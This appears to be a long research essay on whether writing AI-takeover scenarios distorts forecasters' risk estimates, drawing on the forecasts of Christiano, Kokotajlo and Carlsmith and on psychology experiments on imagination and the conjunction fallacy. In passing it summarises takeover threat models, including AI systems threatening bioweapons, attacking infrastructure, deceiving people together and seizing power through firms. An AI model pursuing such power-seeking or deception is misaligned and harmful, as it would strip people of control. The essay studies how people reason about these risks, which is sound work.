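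Christiano's estimates of 22% in 2023 and 50% in 2026 assume different conditions. The 22% allows for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover, while the 50% is for building AI as quickly and easily as possible. In the discussion under his 2023 estimates, Christiano also gave a figure of about 50% for the AI systems that humans build if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. That condition isn't identical to the 2026 one, but on the closest comparison available, his view of the danger of careless development hardly changed in three and a half years.

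His view of the timing moved a great deal. In 2023 he put 15% on advanced AI within about seven years, and in 2026 he put about a third on superintelligence within one. A rough calculation separates timing from danger. If only superintelligence could take control in the coming year, then

P(loss of control) = P(superintelligence) × P(loss of control | superintelligence)

If the left side is 10% and the chance of superintelligence is one third, the last factor is about 30%. With the 4% he gave in September on the left, it is about 12%. The 22% from 2023 lies between them. The calculation is crude, partly because the one-third figure assumes that nobody slows down and the other two don't. But it suggests that a change in timing could account for most of his alarm without any change in how likely he thinks superintelligence is to escape control.

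Even the apparent rise from 4% to 10% between September and November may not be real. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is about 3%, so someone who still put the risk at 4% could truthfully say it was more like 10% than 1%.

Christiano's 2019 and 2021 stories have no dates, so he could hardly have learned from them that AI would arrive sooner. He says he learned it from measured progress. He told Patel that he was generally happy with many of the things he had written, and that his most obvious mistake was expecting things to move much more slowly than they had.

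### What researchers work on

Stories have had a clearer effect on Christiano's choice of research. In their work on eliciting latent knowledge, he and his colleagues dropped one training method after another, each because of a story about how it could fail. The published report shows which story led them to drop which method, so readers don't have to rely on his memory.

His decision to join OpenAI's board was different. He wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon, that the industry wasn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He based these views on evidence and incidents.

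Kokotajlo's team also changed its priorities because of a story. While drafting *AI 2040*, its members noticed that the inspection technology was missing. The discovery is easy to trace to the writing because it came at a particular point in the plot.

### When a picture makes an argument feel real

People sometimes accept an argument without feeling worried by it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about AI risk, had already accepted the arguments for the danger, but he became more worried when he saw clever AI agents living in a simulated, vaguely human environment. He treats this as a mistake, reasoning that if he would have predicted a year earlier that he'd see something like this, seeing it shouldn't have changed his mind much.

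An essayist who discussed Carlsmith's case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, called it a failure of imagination instead. On this view, a person can agree with an abstract argument without picturing what it implies for the actual world, so they have no gut reaction until something supplies the details. A story could supply them in advance. The person's stated probability might then stay the same while their fear rose to match it. That could affect what they do next, since people don't often change jobs over a risk they accept but don't feel.

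Patel had a similar experience when he interviewed the researcher Carl Shulman in 2023. Shulman described how misaligned AI systems might take over, including by threatening to release bioweapons, attacking infrastructure through computer networks, building robot armies, and offering technology to countries that cooperate. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel described the interview as the episode with "the biggest impact on my worldview". Shulman also discussed detecting deception, economic growth and the far future, so it's unclear how much of that impact came from the takeover scenario.

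### Researchers who were not convinced

Shulman thought that people rarely explain in detail how a takeover would work, and that this is a sticking point for some listeners. He told Patel that if something is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to come up with concrete examples of how it might happen. By the same reasoning, a researcher who tries hard to write a convincing takeover story and fails should become less worried.

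Failing to find a convincing story should change a researcher's view more than succeeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives a disaster a 30% chance. If the danger is real, the researcher has a 90% chance of finding a convincing story. If it isn't, the chance is 60%, because a good writer can make many false things convincing. Success raises the probability of disaster to 0.27 / 0.69, or 39%, while failure lowers it to 0.03 / 0.31, or 10%. If researchers use stories as tests, some of them should have become much less worried after failing to find a convincing one.

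Clear cases are hard to find, but two come close. In mid-2021, a reviewer of a long report on the risk from power-seeking AI concluded that doom scenarios rely on quite specific premises, in which either many AI systems deceive people together over a long period or one improves so suddenly that nobody can respond. In other cases, the reviewer expected people to correct misbehaving systems much more easily than the report assumed, and so thought doom substantially less likely. The reviewer compared this estimate with the report's, though, not with an earlier one of their own.

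The other case is the essayist, who was assessing a paper by Ngo and two colleagues. The essayist first described a future in which AI systems become traders, assistants and managers, and try to make Walmart profitable through ordinary business planning. The essayist couldn't see why such systems would come to want enough power to threaten civilisation, and compared them to a good father, who wants some money for his children but not all the money in the world.

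The essayist then tried to write the missing steps. In this second story, companies hand more and more control to AI managers that plan for the whole firm, and the economy fills with firms that are slightly misaligned and too powerful to challenge. People's share of resources shrinks. The essayist didn't know how plausible this story was and declined to call it the most likely future. The exercise shows which step the essayist found weak, but the essayist doesn't report worrying less as a result.

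Researchers have also come to doubt a whole type of story. Most respondents to the 2020 survey thought a single hostile superintelligence was less likely than they had when they entered the field. They may have tried to picture it and found it unconvincing, but they may also have been persuaded by arguments against it or by watching AI develop gradually at several companies.

Contrary cases may be scarce partly because a researcher who gets stuck writing a frightening story has only an unfinished draft, which is less likely to be published than a finished story. Suppose twenty researchers try to write such a story, and ten become more worried and ten less. If eight of the first group publish but only one of the second, readers will see eight cases of increased worry for every case of reduced worry, even though equal numbers changed their minds in each direction.

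### Why self-reports can't separate the causes

Researchers write stories over months, so it can be hard to tell whether the writing or something else changed their minds. Kokotajlo's forecast moved while he was writing *AI 2027*, but he was also following new AI systems, playing war games and reading other people's comments, any of which could have moved it.

Much of what goes into a story is knowledge the writer already had. Kokotajlo attributes the accuracy of *What 2026 looks like* to having followed the field for a while and knowing the relevant trends. He says dozens of people could have written something as accurate, and that he was in a sense putting into words what experts already knew. An idea he had while writing may have depended on years of reading, and he can't know whether he would have had it a month later without writing the story.

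Memory is also unreliable. In the same interview, Kokotajlo first placed the vignettes workshop in 2019, two years before his 2021 post, then decided that he must have misremembered and that the post had probably grown out of the workshop. If he was unsure which event led to the post, his account of how one thought led to another deserves some caution.

People also have reasons to credit one cause over another. Kokotajlo told his interviewer that he hoped to inspire many others to write scenarios, so he had reason to remember what writing had taught him. Christiano was explaining to the public why it should be alarmed, which naturally calls for test results and incidents that others can examine, even if a story mattered more to him privately. Kokotajlo's account could therefore give stories too much credit, and Christiano's too little, without either man misleading anyone.

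A story's effect on a researcher's views may be inseparable, even in principle, from the effect of evidence, because a story can change how strongly its author reacts to evidence. If Christiano was more alarmed by the evaluation incident because he had already described something like it, then part of his alarm depended on both the story and the incident, and there is no correct way to divide that part between them.

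A researcher could learn more by recording a probability before writing a story and again after finishing it, but before showing the story to anyone. A comparison group would follow the same news for the same weeks and write nothing. But the estimates are noisy. Christiano said in 2023 that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If other researchers vary as much, noise alone would give the change between two of a person's estimates a standard deviation of about 20 points. To detect an average effect of 5 points from writing, at the usual threshold of two standard errors, an experimenter would need about 128 people in each group. The total would be more than three times the 75 researchers who answered the 2020 survey.

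## Can writing a story mislead its author?

It is hard to establish whether stories have changed researchers' minds, but psychologists have good evidence that stories can change minds for bad reasons. People who imagine an event tend to think it more likely afterwards, even if they have learned nothing about it. If AI researchers react the same way, writing a failure story will tend to raise its author's estimate of the risk, whether or not the story is any good.

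### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its win-loss record showed no such effect. In both experiments, having some students also explain the event they had imagined made no further difference.

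Other experimenters, some of them before Carroll, found a similar effect when people explained sports results, psychiatric case histories or their own performance. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed these experiments and proposed a cause. To explain how something could happen, a person has to assume temporarily that it does, then judge how well the evidence fits. While assuming it, they look for facts that support it and neglect the alternatives.

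Kokotajlo's year-by-year method is similar. By the time he reached 2026 in *What 2026 looks like*, he was supposing that four years of his own guesses were true. The method keeps a story consistent, but according to Koehler it should also make the author more confident in the story.

Explaining an imagined event can make it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an earlier experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and then explained why the patient might later have committed suicide, or given money to the Peace Corps. They rated the event as more likely even though they knew it was hypothetical. In another experiment, people who had explained an invented theory remained more confident in it a week later. More recently, Tešić and Hahn called the rise in confidence a consistent finding.

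People also judge an outcome unlikely if they find it hard to imagine. A researcher who can't write a convincing AI takeover may therefore conclude that takeover is improbable, even if they got stuck only because they ran out of ideas or know too little about how armies work.

### Details make a story more convincing and less likely

A story with more details can't be more probable than the same story with fewer. For any two events A and B,

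P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, to 142 undergraduates. Then they asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer.

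Some psychologists think people take "probable" in this question to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by asking people which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the two statements side by side.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on forecasters is closer to the work of AI researchers. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average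 estimates were 0.14% and 0.47%. Adding the invasion as a possible cause more than tripled the estimate, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone.

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. The second group may have learned from the question a way that relations could break down. If so, the first group's estimate was too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. Similarly, someone who becomes more worried after writing a failure story may have found a route to disaster they had overlooked, in which case their higher estimate corrects an earlier mistake.

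The rule helps tell these cases apart. Someone who thinks there is a 0.47% chance of an invasion followed by a diplomatic break has to give at least 0.47% to a break from any cause. Likewise, a researcher who comes to find a particular takeover story likely should think takeover in general is at least as likely. If they won't, the details have made the story seem likely to them without convincing them that takeover is.

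Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but said they could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate a probability. One reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The other is that people who rely on scenarios overrate outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. An author who writes a story in which a well-organised treaty succeeds may therefore think success likelier than it is, and give too little weight to the many small ways a treaty can collapse.

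Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought these findings into the discussion of AI. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in that person's predictions. In an essay on "burdensome details", he advises people to feel each added detail as a burden that needs its own support. In a third essay, he criticises arguing from films such as *The Terminator* as though their events had really happened. He adds that a storyteller must choose one outcome for each event, however unsure they are, because a plot can't include a list of probabilities.

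Kokotajlo tries to avoid the problem by choosing the outcomes he considers most likely. But anyone who writes a scenario this way still has to pick a winner for every election and a date for every breakthrough, which makes them look more certain than they are.

### Ten steps and five routes

Suppose a failure story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. Every step sounds likely, but the chance of the whole story is

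0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Now suppose that there are five separate routes to the same disaster, each with a 4% chance. A critic could fairly call every one of them far-fetched. But if no two of them can happen together, the chance of the disaster is

5 × 4% = 20%

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If they overlap heavily, for example because they all depend on the same failure of alignment research, the chance is lower still. In the extreme case, all five are the same route and the chance is 4%.

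These sums are compatible because an added detail splits a story's probability into two parts:

P(story) = P(story with the detail) + P(story without it)

A detail can make a scenario less likely without changing the risk it illustrates. If *AI 2027* gave Vance a 30% chance of winning the 2028 election, for example, naming him as the winner cut the scenario's probability by 70%. But the risk of an AI takeover includes takeovers under any president, so naming him didn't change that risk.

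Other steps do affect the whole class of stories. Suppose the ten steps are independent and each is 80% likely. Suppose also that four of them are necessary and together sufficient for takeover, while the other six only specify who does what, and where. The chance of the story is still 11%, but the chance of takeover is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Multiplying all ten probabilities shows only that the story is unlikely, which most writers of these stories say at the start. To show that the risk is low, a critic has to show that a step in every route to takeover is unlikely.

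This is also why a story can be far less likely than its ending. Christiano put the overall probability of AI takeover at 22%, but multiplying the percentiles in the note to his 2021 story gave less than 1% for the story itself.

### The opposite error

People can also make an outcome look too unlikely by dividing it into steps. Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

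One source of the error is that people estimate a later step without really supposing that the earlier ones have happened. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong, in which case he passes each stage with a probability of 95%. Otherwise he is weak, and passes each stage with a probability of 40%. His chance of passing the first stage is

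0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 51%

Multiplying 51% by itself six times gives a little under 2%. But a candidate who has passed several stages is probably strong, so his chance at each later stage is higher. The correct answer is

0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 15%

which is more than eight times as large.

The steps of a failure story often depend on one another. If auditors have already missed several frauds by AI systems, they will probably miss the next one too. Someone who gives the seventh fraud the same chance of being missed as the first has ignored the evidence about the auditors from the earlier misses.

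People also hesitate to call anything 98% likely, and ten cautious estimates of 80% multiply to about 11%. A list of stages can leave out ways around one of them, so the event can happen even if a "necessary" stage fails.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains the best-known estimate of this kind in AI safety. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems that seek power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the question into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

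| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and acts on them strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
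| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's original answer was therefore about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that raised it to more than 10%.

A failure story and Carlsmith's argument both have steps, but his are much broader. His fifth step is true whether people lose control gradually or in a coup, and whichever company or country is involved. Multiplying the probabilities of his steps therefore estimates the probability of a large class of stories, while doing the same for *AI 2027* gives the probability of a single story.

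His estimate can still suffer from the multiple-stage fallacy. If his probability for each step was 10 percentage points too low (5 for the last, which can't exceed 100%), the product should have been about 13%, more than double his original figure. His third step may also be unnecessary, because even if safe systems were only slightly harder to build, one careless company might skip the extra work and deploy a dangerous system.

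Dividing the question into steps doesn't make people agree, either. Reviewers who put their own numbers on Carlsmith's six steps reached overall estimates from far below 1% to more than 75%. But their numbers for each step show where they disagree, which a single figure for the risk can't do.

People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, and to underestimate it when they multiply the probabilities of its steps. A researcher can use both methods and compare the answers. If the overall impression is 40% and the product is 5%, at least one is wrong, and the researcher can look for a step they rated too unlikely or a detail that made the story seem too plausible.

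### Are more branches the cure?

In her jasmi.news interview with Kokotajlo, Sun raised the objection that a scenario creates an illusion of certainty. She said the early predictions in *AI 2027* may sound reasonable, but multiplying all the probabilities up to 2027 gives a very low probability. She also said the format might lead people to work on the wrong problems.

Kokotajlo agreed that the danger is real. He said the probability of events following *AI 2027* exactly is "extremely small", though he still expected them to resemble it in many ways. He proposed writing more scenarios, arguing that people who can see a tree of possible futures won't mistake one branch for a prophecy. His team was already working on two more branches of *AI 2027*.

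His remedy has some experimental support. Hirt and Markman tested it on 115 baseball fans during the season, in May and June 1993. They asked some of the fans to suppose that the Montreal Expos had won their seven-team division and to write down what might explain it. Some of these fans did the same for a second team. All the fans then estimated the chance that the Expos would win.

| What the fans had explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
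|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of the fan's own choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining one outcome raised its estimated chance by 23 points, and explaining a plausible alternative as well removed most or all of that increase. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to do well, hardly reduced it. Fans who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs also gave a higher ranking to the Philadelphia Phillies, who went on to win the division, although nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. Considering one real alternative had apparently reminded them that there were others. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield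 and Fan, 2007) cites a 2004 study that also found that the alternative has to be plausible.

Kokotajlo's remedy should therefore work best if the author finds the other branches believable. His team wrote a hopeful ending to *AI 2027* but called that ending's technical assumptions optimistic. If they doubted it roughly as much as baseball fans doubted the Marlins, writing it may have done little to balance their view. A hopeful ending written by someone who expects one might help them more.

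Considering alternatives with the same general outcome may also help. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, students read about an upcoming game between two invented high school football teams. Some explained both a narrow and a convincing win by the same team, and their predictions were about as balanced as those of students who had explained nothing. But they still remembered more of the facts that favoured that team. This memory bias matters more for an AI researcher than for the students, because the researcher may draw on such memories for years.

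When people put a probability on each branch of a story and add them up, the total can be too high. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains why. People judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself, and a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more probable. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "a natural cause".

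Tversky and Koehler tested whether participants take the extra words as a hint from the experimenter. They asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equals the last digit of the participant's telephone number. The digit couldn't be a hint, but the estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%.

The error doesn't always go in this direction. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that when a question has only two possible answers, people's probabilities for them sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less.

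*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes a large effect that the political psychologist Philip Tetlock found among experts. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the outcomes into many smaller scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of ill feeling. The probabilities the experts gave these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average.

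Tetlock called people who combine many small ideas and change their minds readily "foxes", and people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". The foxes had been more accurate in ordinary forecasting, but they did worse in this exercise. The probabilities they gave their scenarios added up to 2.09. When they adjusted the numbers to add up to 1, the results didn't match their first answers, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. They had probably found it too easy to see how each scenario could happen.

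An invented example shows how this could affect estimates of AI risk. A researcher gives AI takeover 20% and all other futures 80%. They then write five takeover stories, find each one fairly convincing, and give each 8%, which makes 40%. The total is now 120%, so they scale everything down until it adds up to 100%. Takeover has risen to

40 / 120 ≈ 33%

though the researcher hasn't learned anything. If they had divided the other futures just as finely, and those had also doubled, to 160%, takeover would have gone back to 40 / 200 = 20%. Researchers have written many more detailed stories about how AI could go wrong than about how it could go well, so an error of this kind would tend to exaggerate the risk.

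The sum of five routes at 4% each has the same weakness. If the estimator exaggerated each route's probability as much as Tetlock's experts did on average, the true total is closer to 13% than 20%.

Tetlock's result is consistent with Hirt and Markman's because the participants had different tasks. The baseball fans thought about an alternative and then gave one estimate for one outcome, while Tetlock's experts gave an estimate for every branch. Kokotajlo's tree could therefore help people keep several futures in mind, but they would do better to estimate the total chance of takeover before dividing it among the branches, and to be suspicious if the branches add up to a much larger figure.

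### Scenario planning and training

Businesses have used scenario planning for decades. Managers develop a few good accounts of the future and try not to prefer one until they have examined the others. Litchfield and Fan wrote in 2007 that rigorous studies of the method were scarce, so its long use in business is weak evidence that it improves judgement.

In two experiments, participants considered thefts by employees at an invented burger chain. Those who had to give several explanations for the thefts came up with more detailed alternatives and were more willing to gather information before acting. But some of the benefit disappeared because people with several good explanations can feel that they need no more data. Similarly, a researcher with a dozen plausible stories may feel well informed about AI takeover without having any new evidence.

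The order of writing may matter too. Litchfield and Fan describe an earlier experiment in which people explained two opposite theories before seeing any data. This worked as well as explaining one theory and then its opposite, and it also made both theories seem more plausible while people were still forming their views. The *AI 2027* team, which wrote its hopeful ending second, might have learned more by sketching both endings before working for months on either.

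Training can also help. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes how the organisers of a large forecasting project trained participants in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year. The scenario course included checking that the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do. Collins calls this training a rare exception, because there is little evidence that teaching people to overcome their biases improves their decisions.

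Asking for numbers of cases instead of percentages takes even less effort. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible. When they asked about the number of men out of 100, the share fell to 25%, and when they also asked how many of the 100 were over 55, it fell to 11%. A researcher could similarly ask how many of 100 possible futures contain an AI takeover, and then how many of those contain the particular takeover in the story.

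### Do the experiments apply to researchers?

Most participants in these experiments were students who spent a few minutes on a question they had little reason to care about. Christiano has been rewriting his stories for years, and Kokotajlo's team spent months on one scenario and invited more than 100 people to criticize it. It isn't clear that the same bias would persist after so much revision and criticism.

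Knowledge gives limited protection. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, the people who knew most about baseball or football were less affected by what they had explained. But Tversky and Kahneman also asked more than 100 practising doctors which symptoms a patient was likely to have, and on average, in 91% of answers, the doctors rated a rare symptom together with a common one as more probable than the rare symptom alone. The forecasters in Istanbul made the same mistake despite their experience.

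AI researchers may also be less expert in the relevant sense than either group. A doctor has seen many patients with the same condition, and a baseball fan has seen many seasons, but nobody has seen an AI takeover or a successful transition to superintelligence. Researchers' extensive knowledge of how AI systems work helps them judge some steps of a story, but they have no past cases to show how such scenarios usually end.

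Expecting criticism also seems to help. Hirt and Markman describe an experiment in which people knew that the researchers would compare their judgements with those of experts, and that they would have to justify them to others. These people didn't show the usual bias when they assessed evidence. Somebody who posts a failure story under their own name is in roughly the same situation. But in another experiment, telling people to be unbiased didn't work.

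The critics must also suggest the right alternatives. Several readers of Christiano's 2021 story proposed other disasters, such as a war or AI propaganda, that might come first. These are reasons to think his story less likely, but they do little to make a good outcome easier to imagine. An author who answers forty comments like these may be unlikely to overestimate the chance of their own story but still prone to overestimate the chance of disaster in general.

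Rewriting a story for years could weaken or strengthen the bias. The writer has more time to notice weak steps and consider alternatives. But in some experiments, people who imagined an event repeatedly came to think it more likely than people who imagined it once, and a researcher who redrafts a takeover story for years imagines a takeover many times.

The baseball experiment gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. The estimate for the Expos rose from 46% to 69%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If writing a failure story had the same effect, a researcher who began at 10% would finish at about 22%. This is probably near the upper end for a careful researcher, since the fans had considered only one outcome and nobody had criticised their explanations. Even half this effect, a rise of about 6 percentage points, would be larger than Carlsmith's 2022 revision if his new estimate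 was only slightly above 10%.

There is a little evidence that writing a story doesn't stop its author from changing their views. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for advanced AI later during 2025, after the team had spent months imagining an intelligence explosion in 2027. But forecasters can correct dates using new measurements of AI, which come out every few months. They have no comparable way to correct their estimates of how likely a superintelligent AI is to turn against people.
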